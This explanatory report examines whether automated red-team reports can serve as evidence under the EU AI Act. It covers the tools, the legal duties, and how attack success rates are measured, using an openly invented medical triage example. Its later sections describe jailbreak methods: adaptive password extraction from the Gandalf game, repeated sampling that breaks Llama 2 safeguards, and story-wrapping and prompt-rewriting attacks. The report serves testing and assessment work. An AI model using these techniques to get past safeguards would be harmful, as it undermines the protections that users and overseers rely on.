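# Can automated red-team reports serve as evidence in AI conformity assessment?

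## What an automated red-team report contains and who relies on it

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product or system meets specified requirements. Manufacturers of toys, lifts and pacemakers have gone through it for decades. Providers of AI systems now face it too, most prominently under the European Union's AI Act. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

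Automated red teaming is a recent practice in which software generates or selects attacks on an AI system, sends them, scores the replies and produces a report. Engineers built the tools to find faults that somebody could then fix, but the reports are now also used to help show that a system is acceptable. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) places red-team runs at the centre of the technical file that a provider prepares for the AI Act. That file may go to an assessor at a regulator or notified body, who must decide how much weight to give the report as evidence. A notified body is an outside organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessment.

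### From requirement to certificate

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a chain of steps that starts with a requirement. In one example, a standard for water pipes sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and the method for testing it. A laboratory tests a sample under pressure and records the result. A reviewer then decides whether the laboratory's report demonstrates that the pipe meets the standard and, if it does, issues an attestation, a formal statement of conformity. Surveillance may follow, to check that the statement remains true.

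The laboratory's report and the attestation are separate documents with separate authors. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, classifies testing as a form of "determination" and covers review, decision and attestation in a separate chapter. Carnahan and Phelps write that testing can be the basis for an attestation but does not include one, so a red-team report marked "PASS" is still only a test report.

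Chatbot testing also differs from pipe testing because the pipe standard supplies both the threshold and the method, while a provider testing a chatbot has often had to choose both. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, lists the lack of industry standards as one of the problems with red teaming, because evaluators could not tell what a good exercise looked like.

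The provider makes the AI system and is responsible for it. A testing laboratory, either the provider's own or an outside one, measures the system. An independent certifier reads the evidence and, if satisfied, gives written assurance. Notified bodies do this where EU law requires third-party assessment. An accreditation body checks whether laboratories and certifiers are competent for a defined scope, but does not examine the product. The regulator enforces the law and may ask for the evidence long after the product has gone on sale. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, divides conformity assessment into five levels, with the rules for accreditation bodies at level 1 and the assessed product at level 5.

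Many products are never certified. According to the reference site StandardsPortal, a manufacturer may test and inspect its own product and declare that it conforms, but only a third party can certify or accredit. The AI Act provides for both self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. CEN-CENELEC note that most medical devices that are or contain software now fall into risk classes that require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

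Several parties may therefore use the same red-team report. A provider may base its own declaration on it, a notified body may read it before issuing a certificate, a hospital may ask for it before buying, and a regulator may want it after an incident.

### The parts of the tool

An automated red-team tool has an attack source, a target and a judge, plus some code that adds up the results and prints them.

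The attack source supplies the prompts. It may be a fixed list or an attacker model, which is an AI model that writes or adapts the attacks. The choice of attacker model affects how hard the test is. Srivastava and colleagues observe that older models often make better attackers because they have weaker safeguards and refuse less often to write hostile material, but that the judge needs to be a newer and more capable model. Many tools also alter each prompt before sending it, for example by translating, rewording or encoding it.

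The target is the AI system under test, in a stated version and configuration. It can be a bare language model or a complete application with its filters, databases and instructions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Microsoft's own operations, warns that attacks on a model alone may not carry over to the product built on it. Tests that ignore the product's other components will probably also miss weaknesses that a real attacker could use.

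The judge decides whether a reply counts as a failure. Some judges are simple rules that search the reply for particular words, such as a phrase of refusal. Others are language models working from written criteria, and a person can do the job as well. From the judge's decisions the tool calculates an attack success rate, which Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

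Here N is the number of attack attempts, xᵢ is the i-th attack prompt, M(xᵢ) is the target's reply, and E is the judge, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Different judges can therefore produce different scores from the same replies. Tools that make several attempts at each attack goal also need a counting rule. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the tool might record one goal achieved out of one, or one success out of ten.

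An automated red-team run usually produces more than one file. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe three outputs from their tool, garak. A full log records each prompt with the settings, the target's replies and the judge's results. A "hit log" holds only the exchanges that the judge counted as failures. A web page summarises the run. The summary is the output most likely to reach an assessor, but it is the least informative. Its headline figures also depend on which of several published vulnerability lists garak uses to group the results. If the judge records no failures, the hit log is empty, and any failures the judge missed can be found only in the full log.

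### The main open tools

garak, which the chip maker NVIDIA develops, works rather like a network scanner. It sends prepared prompts, up to thousands in a run, and checks the replies for signs of failure. Most of its tests follow a set plan, although some adapt to the target. Erez and colleagues count 82% of its built-in judges as rule-based.

Microsoft's PyRIT is closer to a construction kit, in which the user combines stored prompts, converters that rewrite them and judges of various kinds (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). An "orchestrator" joins these parts into an attack, which can be a single message or a long conversation that an attacker model conducts.

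Webster writes in *Promptfoo vs Garak*, a post on Promptfoo's own blog, that the tool runs from the command line and generates attacks tailored to the application. The comparison site AppSec Santa reports that OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March 2026 and that the tool's core remains open source.

HarmBench and Inspect also often appear in reports. HarmBench is a benchmark of roughly 500 harmful behaviours that includes a trained classifier to judge responses. Inspect, a platform from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers prompt databases and ready-made code for running automated benchmarks.

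The tools do not share a vocabulary, which is a nuisance for anyone comparing reports:

| Part | Name in garak | Name in PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Attack source | Probe | Dataset, or an orchestrator with an attacker model |
| Alteration of prompts | Buff | Converter |
| Target | Generator | Target |
| Judge | Detector | Scorer |
| Record of the run | Report log and hit log | Memory |

Two of these names can mislead. In garak, the "generator" is the system under test, not the source of the attacks. In PyRIT, a "target" is any endpoint the software sends data to, so the configuration may also list the attacker model and the judge as targets.

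### Benchmarks, adaptive campaigns and human testers

A fixed benchmark sends the same prompts to every system, so its scores are comparable. Ofcom counts this as an advantage over red teaming, where the attacks change from one exercise to the next. But a benchmark covers only the harms its makers had in mind. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking on this ground, noting that a new capability may bring a kind of harm that no dataset yet covers.

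In an adaptive campaign, each attack depends on what came before. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the method on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. They told an attacker model, GPT-4o, to obtain the password. PyRIT kept the conversation history so the attacker could revise its approach after each reply, while Gandalf did not retain earlier attempts. The attacker extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4.

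The effect of adaptation depends on the system but can be very large. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which attackers who tailored their methods to a set of recent defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the same defences had reported attack success rates near zero in static tests. An assessor should therefore interpret a 0% from a fixed list of attacks differently from a 0% from a determined adaptive campaign, even though the two look identical in a summary table.

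Human red teaming is the oldest of these practices. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace it to the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and they criticize AI developers for narrowing it. They describe red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a mixed team questions a project's assumptions from its inception and searching for flaws in the finished model is only a small part of the work. If they are right, an automated report covers the part of red teaming that is easiest to automate, and an assessor cannot infer from it that anybody asked whether the system should work as it does.

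Human red-teaming is also slow and expensive. Ofcom cites Anthropic, which needed eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 paid workers. But people contribute knowledge of the subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges work well on simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

In practice the categories overlap. garak has some adaptive tests, PyRIT can run benchmarks, and human testers use both. An assessor therefore cannot tell from a tool's name what kind of test was run, and has to check the configuration and logs.

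### An invented report on a triage assistant

The following example and all its figures are invented. A provider has built a medical triage assistant on a language model. Patients describe their symptoms, and the assistant advises them how urgently they need care. The provider submits an automated red-team report to a notified body as part of its evidence. The report covers two categories of failure.

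Category A covers unsafe dosage advice. The tool sent 520 prompts and collected one reply to each. The prompts came from 52 families, each containing ten variants of the same attack. The judge recorded no failures.

Category B is disclosure of other patients' data. Here the judge flagged 26 of 520 replies, an attack success rate of 5%.

The judge makes mistakes, and in this example their size is known:

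| | Category A: unsafe dosage advice | Category B: other patients' data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 520 (52 families of ten) | 520 |
| Replies flagged as failures | 0 | 26 |
| True failures that the judge catches | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags | Almost none | 4% |

It is too early to treat the category A result as good or the category B result as bad. In category A, the judge misses one in five true failures, and the 520 prompts are repetitive. In category B, some of the 26 flags may be false alarms, and some real disclosures may not have been counted. Whether one patient's data can reach another patient also depends on the database permissions as well as the model, so if the provider connected only the model to the tool, much of category B would be untested.

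### Admission, weight and sufficiency

"Can this report serve as evidence?" runs together three questions that an assessor has to answer separately.

Admission is the decision whether the report may enter the file. It depends on the rules of the procedure and on whether the test concerns the requirement at issue. The decision is normally a yes or no, and admitting a report implies very little about its quality.

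Weight is how far the report should move the assessor's opinion. Carnahan and Phelps write that the value of conformity assessment depends on the competence, consistency and impartiality of those who perform it, and on whether the standard they apply is suitable. The triage report's weight depends on matters such as the judge's errors, the 52 families, the version of the tool and who ran it, so two reports with the same figures could deserve very different weight.

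A report is sufficient if it would be enough on its own. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord cannot establish that the whole pot is safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. Medical software is a closer precedent. CEN-CENELEC reports that under the EU's earlier medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their full quality system for assessment, even where the law also offered routes based on checking the product. Their reason was that nobody can test software exhaustively. Ofcom likewise advises firms not to rely on red teaming alone.

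Whether a report is sufficient evidence can also depend on whether the decision is to grant or refuse a certificate. A single exchange might be enough to refuse one if a clinician or engineer confirms from the category B log that the assistant gave one patient another patient's records. Granting a certificate would require more evidence than the 520 unflagged replies in category A.

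## What EU law lets a test report prove

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, largely settles whether a red-team report may be included in the assessment file, but lets the assessor decide how much weight to give it. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive areas like hiring or policing. Conformity assessment for these systems covers the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, so a test report can help to prove conformity only where its results bear on one of those requirements.

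*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules and changed parts of the assessment procedure, but left the testing duties almost unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to Articles 9 and 15 or to Annexes IV, VI and VII. In Article 17, the regulation rewrote only the paragraph that adjusts the duty to the provider's size.

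### The testing duties

Article 9 requires a provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Testing helps the provider choose safety measures, and it must also ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the requirements. A report full of failures can be very useful for choosing safety measures. The 26 flags in category B of the triage report could have served this purpose if the provider had traced them, repaired the fault and run the test again before applying for a certificate.

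The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's intended purpose. The Act sets no figures, such as a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of prompts. The provider therefore chooses the threshold, and the assessor has to examine both that choice and when the provider made it.

The triage report records no flagged replies among 520 in category A, but it gives no threshold. Without a test plan signed before the run, the provider could have picked its threshold after seeing the score. If such a plan had allowed at most one unsafe dosage reply per thousand attacks, the assessor could ask whether 520 prompts are enough to support that figure and whether that rate is tolerable for advice about medicines. Annex IV also obliges the provider to explain why its performance metrics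 are appropriate for the system, so the provider should justify in the file its use of the attack success rate.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, again without a number. Its fifth paragraph, the closest to red teaming, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The listed threats include poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. A tool that only sends prompts to a finished system will reveal little about poisoned training data, so even an excellent report from it would cover only part of the fifth paragraph.

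The categories in a red-team report do not always match the legal requirements. Category B, the disclosure of other patients' data, fits well under attacks on confidentiality, and data protection law applies to it separately. Category A is harder to place because a patient who talks the assistant into unsafe dosage advice is an ordinary user, and not obviously an "unauthorised third party". The result may belong under Article 9 as foreseeable misuse, or under accuracy in Article 15. The provider should state which requirement each category is meant to support, because the people who wrote the tool's categories probably did not have the AI Act in mind.

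The Omnibus added a cross-reference to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. High-risk systems that fall within that Act and meet its conditions count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Accuracy and robustness still need their own evidence.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a documented quality management system, with written procedures for tests before, during and after development that state how often to run them. One report cannot prove that such a system exists, though it can cast doubt on it. If the procedures call for a red-team run on every release and the latest report covers a version from two releases ago, the assessor has found a problem with the procedures, whatever the score was.

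Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the provider's testing procedures, data and metrics, and to include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". This nearly settles whether a red-team report is admitted, because if the provider ran the test as part of its testing, the report belongs in the file even if the assessor thinks little of it. The assessor can also expect the full log, not just the summary or the hit log. The word "all" suggests that a provider should not file only its one clean run and omit the earlier ones, although the annex does not define a test report.

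An automated tool can date a test report, but a responsible person at the provider or its laboratory has to sign it. The Act does not specify what the signatory is vouching for, so an assessor should ask whether the signature means that the run took place as described or that the signatory has checked the judge's decisions.

The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller companies may present it in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

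### Who examines the evidence

Article 43 provides different routes for different systems, and one of them does not require anyone outside the company to read the report before the system goes on sale.

| High-risk system | Route | Who assesses before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, where the provider has applied harmonised standards in full | Internal control (Annex VI) or notified body (Annex VII), at the provider's choice | Provider or notified body | 2 December 2027 |
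| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in the other areas of Annex III, such as education, employment, credit and policing | Annex VI | Provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products listed in Annex I, Section A, such as lifts and medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with parts of Annex VII added | Depends on the product law; usually a notified body for medical software | 2 August 2028 |

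Internal control under Annex VI requires the provider to verify its own quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and check that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. A national authority can later demand proof of conformity, so the first independent reader of a red-team report may be a regulator investigating an incident.

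If police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority assesses it in place of the notified body. The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing certain systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust that work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. This arrangement excludes AI systems related to products in Annex I.

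Medical devices still follow the sectoral route under the July 2026 text. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly, but left the two medical device regulations in Section A. A future amendment could move them too, so an assessor should check the current version of Annex I.

A system in this group is high-risk only if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires third-party assessment. In the worked example, the triage assistant is a medical device in a class that a notified body must assess. That body therefore follows the medical device procedure and checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. The provider prepares one set of technical documentation for both laws and may include its AI testing in procedures it already has. Under the amended Article 43(3),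 the notified body must also assess the quality management system required by Article 17.

How much scrutiny the report receives depends heavily on how the system is classified. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients under essential services. The Omnibus clarifies that a listed triage system that is also a medical device follows the medical device route. If the system is not a medical device, its provider uses internal control, and nobody outside the provider has to review the same 520 prompts.

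The notified body must also be competent to assess the type of system. Bodies already designated under medical device law may assess compliance with the AI requirements for now if the authorities have checked them against parts of Article 31, which covers independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new Annex XIV gives codes for the scope of each designation. The relevant codes for the triage assistant would be AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0301, for generative AI.

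The Commission may still reduce the requirements for medical AI. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where product laws already give equivalent or better protection, and in those areas it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. By 2028, a medical device rule could have replaced one of the testing duties described above.

### What a notified body can demand

A notified body can work from more than what the provider sends. Points 4.3 to 4.5 of the European Commission's *Annex VII* page set out its powers, and Article 43(3) extends them to medical devices and other regulated products.

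Point 4.3 requires the notified body to examine the technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, the body also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, remotely if appropriate. For the triage assistant, the obvious request is for the prompts, because anyone who reads them can see how repetitive they are.

Annex IV already requires test logs in the technical documentation, and a complete log includes the attack prompts, so it should matter little in practice whether those prompts are also a "testing data set". A provider might argue that they are not. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance, and whether attacks fit that definition is debatable. With an adaptive tool, the prompts also do not exist until the run begins.

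Under point 4.4, the notified body may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. In category A, it could ask the provider to have a clinician check a sample of the unflagged replies and to add attacks from new families. In category B, it could ask for a run against the complete application with the patient database connected.

Under the same point, a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". "As appropriate" leaves room for judgement, and the Act does not define "adequate". Even so, a notified body that distrusts a red-team report can hardly note its doubts and issue the certificate anyway. It needs better evidence from the provider or from its own tests, and if neither demonstrates conformity, it should refuse the certificate. To test a chatbot itself, it needs staff who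 can run such tests or a subcontractor whose work it can judge.

Under point 4.5, the notified body can obtain access to the training and trained models, including the relevant parameters, only on a reasoned request, where the access is necessary and all other reasonable means of verification have proved insufficient. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. Most automated red-team tools need only send prompts and read replies, so an assessor should seldom need this access to repeat a run.

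A provider that rents its language model from another company may not hold the model's parameters. Article 25 requires the two companies to have a written agreement specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An assessor who expects to need more than ordinary access to the triage assistant should read that agreement early.

On the full Annex VII route, the notified body either issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. For a medical device, it makes this final decision under medical device law. On both routes, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may run additional tests during these audits. A substantial modification of the AI system requires a new conformity assessment.

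### The legal status of an automated report

Articles 9, 15 and 17 and Annex IV do not mention automated red teaming. They neither exclude a report nor give it extra credit because software wrote the attacks or scored the replies. The European Union's amending regulation mentions red teaming once, in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the binding text) about the new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to that recital, the ban should not stop legitimate testing of whether a system complies with it.

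The Act privileges some other kinds of evidence. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The same holds for common specifications, which the Commission may adopt when suitable standards are missing. A system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme can also be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, if the Official Journal cites the scheme.

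A "PASS" from garak or PyRIT is not on this list. The provider therefore has to explain how the result demonstrates compliance with a particular requirement, and the assessor is free to reject that explanation. This seems sensible while the tools are changing so quickly, but it makes the assessor's job hard, because there is no legal threshold or approved method to rely on.

### Standards and dates

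Harmonised standards are meant to reduce that burden. The first one for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026 and described it as part of a broader suite. The October date often given for the standard is when it took effect as a harmonised standard. According to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks regulation, this happened on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission decision that cites it.

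EN 18286 helps providers comply with Article 17. The drafting is odd because Article 40(1) attaches the presumption of conformity to Section 2 of the chapter, while Article 17 is in Section 3. The paragraph that the Omnibus added to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both sections, which is presumably what legislators intended.

The more important limit for the triage report is that EN 18286 covers a provider's procedures, so a provider can follow it, keep good testing procedures, and still have an assistant that gives dangerous advice. The rest of the suite is still in development, including standards for the technical requirements, which would have to specify how to test a system and what result is good enough. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa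 Anjinho, wanted the Commission to make the process more open. Other documents, such as the ISO/IEC 42119 drafts on testing AI, may be useful in the meantime, but they give a provider no presumption of conformity unless they become harmonised standards and the Official Journal cites them.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, partly because standards were delayed. Legislators originally set 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and its recitals give delays in standards and in setting up national authorities as the reasons. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, accordingly puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

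The assessment procedures in Article 43 have formally applied since August 2026, but the requirements they check were postponed. Until August 2028, a notified body reads the triage report under medical device law, and any check against the AI Act's high-risk requirements is preparation. The amended text also doesn't specify which date applies to a system that is high-risk both as a medical device and under Annex III, so a cautious provider would work to the earlier date.

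If a provider places a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A triage assistant sold to private clinics in 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years if its design hardly changes, though keeping the design stable may be difficult for a product built on a language model.

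### Adversarial testing of general-purpose models

Only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have an explicit duty to conduct adversarial testing, under Article 55, and they never deal with a notified body. These are the most capable models, whose failures could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

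Providers of these models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. This wording comes closer to endorsing testing tools than anything in the high-risk rules, but it names no specific tools and sets no pass mark.

The provider of a general-purpose model answers to the Commission, acting through the AI Office, and receives no certificate under Article 43. It may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The amendment also removed the Commission's power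 to give a code general validity across the EU. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026.

The maker of the triage assistant's underlying model may therefore have done extensive adversarial testing. It must in any case give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, and the triage provider can include this documentation in its file. But tests under Article 55 are meant to find systemic risks in the model and will not normally show whether this assistant recommends a dangerous dose, so the notified body still needs evidence about the finished product.

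## Work out what the attack success rate measures

The triage report gives the notified body two attack success rates, 0% for unsafe dosage advice and 5% for disclosure of other patients' data. The provider had good reason to report percentages, because Article 9 of the AI Act requires metrics and probabilistic thresholds, but specialists disagree about whether red teaming measures anything.

### Search or measurement

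On one view, red teaming is a search for examples of failure. Majumdar and colleagues object to treating it as a contest to collect "gotcha" findings. They want the team to ask what the developers did or neglected to do that could make the system fail in real use. A count of successful attacks does not answer that question. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) quote Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare for quantitative tests, and accept that much red teaming serves only as an "existence proof" that a failure can happen.

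The attack success rate also depends on the red teamers' skill and persistence, as well as on the system, because they look where they expect to find faults and change tactics when something works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can change the outcome. It also warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

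Others want automated testing to supply most of the routine evidence. Srivastava and colleagues argue that human testers are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and overlook some kinds of attack. Automated tests can run continuously as the system changes. But they describe the attack success rate as specific to a session and possibly not reproducible, and suggest several successive runs to get a rough estimate. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who insist that red teaming is not benchmarking, also see a use for testing at scale. A generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeating the prompt helps to estimate how likely a failure is. In one operation they sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

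Which view matters more depends on the decision. An assessor may need only one confirmed failure to refuse a certificate, but a provider that seeks one on the basis of a low attack success rate must explain what that rate measures. The rate alone is not enough. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between competing hypotheses about the system.

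### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the attack success rate to a survival rate in a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Doctors care about these figures because they are estimates for future patients. If the trial had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, nobody would accept the conclusion, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-team studies often make similarly mismatched comparisons.

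To say what an attack success rate estimates, a tester has to specify a "probabilistic threat model" with three components:

- The success criterion defines which replies count as failures. Ideally it matches what an expert would decide when applying a written policy. The tool's judge is a stand-in for that expert.
- The distribution of attack goals describes what attackers want from the system and how common each goal is. The prompts in the test are a sample from it.
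- The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, including the number of attempts.

The triage report gives little detail on any of these. For category A, it does not define an unsafe dose. If a parent asks about a child and the assistant gives the correct adult dose, a pharmacist would call that a failure, but a judge that checks doses against a reference table might not. The report also does not explain why the provider chose those 52 families of attack. Each test consists of one message and one reply, although a worried patient would often ask again.

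Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that the underlying quantities are comparable. Two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, are not. The second, "measurement validity", is that each rate accurately measures its own quantity. Accurate measurement doesn't help if undesirable behaviour is poorly defined. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining it as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", which a tool could detect perfectly.

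Even with only one report, an assessor has to compare the 5% in category B with the threshold in a test plan, the previous version's rate or a competing product's rate, because the figure means little on its own. The threshold and the result therefore need the same definition of attack success rate.

### One attempt or many

Most research on attack success rates concerns jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Despite its name, the rate is usually the share of attack goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. Under one-shot counting, the tool collects one reply for each goal. Under best-of-many counting, it collects several and records a success if any of them is a failure by the target. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

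1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1%, the chance of success is 1% after one attempt and 98% after 392.

Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, which varies a model's output settings, with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B. But their method drew eight replies under each of 49 settings and picked the most promising of the 392, while GCG got a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate with a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all settings, while the success rate for the best of 49 replies rose with the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Most of the method's apparent advantage came from the extra attempts combined with more varied replies.

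An average attack success rate can hide how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose every prompt has a 1% chance of causing a failure in one system. In another, one prompt in a hundred always causes a failure and the rest never do. Both systems have a one-shot attack success rate of 1%, but after 392 attempts at each prompt, the first will have failed at least once on about 98% of the prompts and the second on only 1%.

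Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than simply repeating a prompt. They took 160 prompts from a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a high temperature, 2.0.

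Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8, the default in the popular program Ollama. They used 50 plainly harmful requests and three judges. When they sent each request once, no judge recorded a success. When they sent each one 100 times, the success rate was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Newer models may be much more resistant to repeated attempts, but an assessor cannot tell that from a rate based on one attempt per request.

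Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded on 64% of goals, while one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32%. They then allowed the story attack five replies instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. With these changes, the story attack succeeded on 66% of goals and the rewriting attack on 16%.

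The usual rate also counts a success the same whether it took one query or the whole query budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points this out and proposes a discount for each extra query. This seems useful for a triage assistant, because a fault that appears on the first question can harm ordinary patients, while one that needs 300 attempts matters mainly when somebody is attacking on purpose.

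Some reports add a further threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as "universal" if it works on more than 75% of the goals in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. A jailbreak that works on 70% of the goals in its best field would not be counted.

In category B of the triage report, the 5% is a share of replies. Suppose that its 520 prompts also came from 52 families of ten variants, and that each family represents one goal. The success rate by goal would be 6% if all 26 flags fell in three families, and 50% if each fell in a different family. The provider could count by reply or by goal from the same log. For category B, the share of goals is probably more relevant, because someone who wants another patient's records can rephrase the request for as long as the system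 allows. The share of replies better describes the risk to a patient who asks about a dose once.

### Prompts that are not harmful

An attack success rate can be misleading if answering the prompts would not break the provider's policy. In the evaluation by Chu and colleagues, models appeared to fail on 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts without any jailbreak, and on more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that answering many of them would not break any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. One prompt in the "adult content" category, for example, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues also reported that the political activities category had the highest success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Of the ten prompts in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's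 policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

Harmless prompts inflate the rate when the judge counts any helpful answer as a failure, but in category A they could lower it. If some of the 52 families ask about medicines for which almost no answer would be dangerous, they add to the 520 prompts without testing the assistant. Prompts from outside the product's field can also distort the rate. For a banking chatbot, Srivastava and colleagues would score prompts about banking separately from prompts about other things. A clinician could read one prompt from each of the 52 families in an afternoon and mark those where a bad answer could hurt someone.

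### How the judge's mistakes change the rate

Even with sensible prompts and a clear counting rule, the tool reports what the judge flagged, which may differ from what went wrong. The harm rate is the true probability of a failure per trial. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies it flags.

If the harm rate is h, real failures make up a share h of the replies, and the judge flags TPR × h of them correctly. Harmless replies make up the remaining 1 − h, and the judge wrongly flags FPR × (1 − h). The expected attack success rate is the sum:

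expected rate = TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h)

This assumes one reply per goal and a judge whose error rates stay the same throughout the run.

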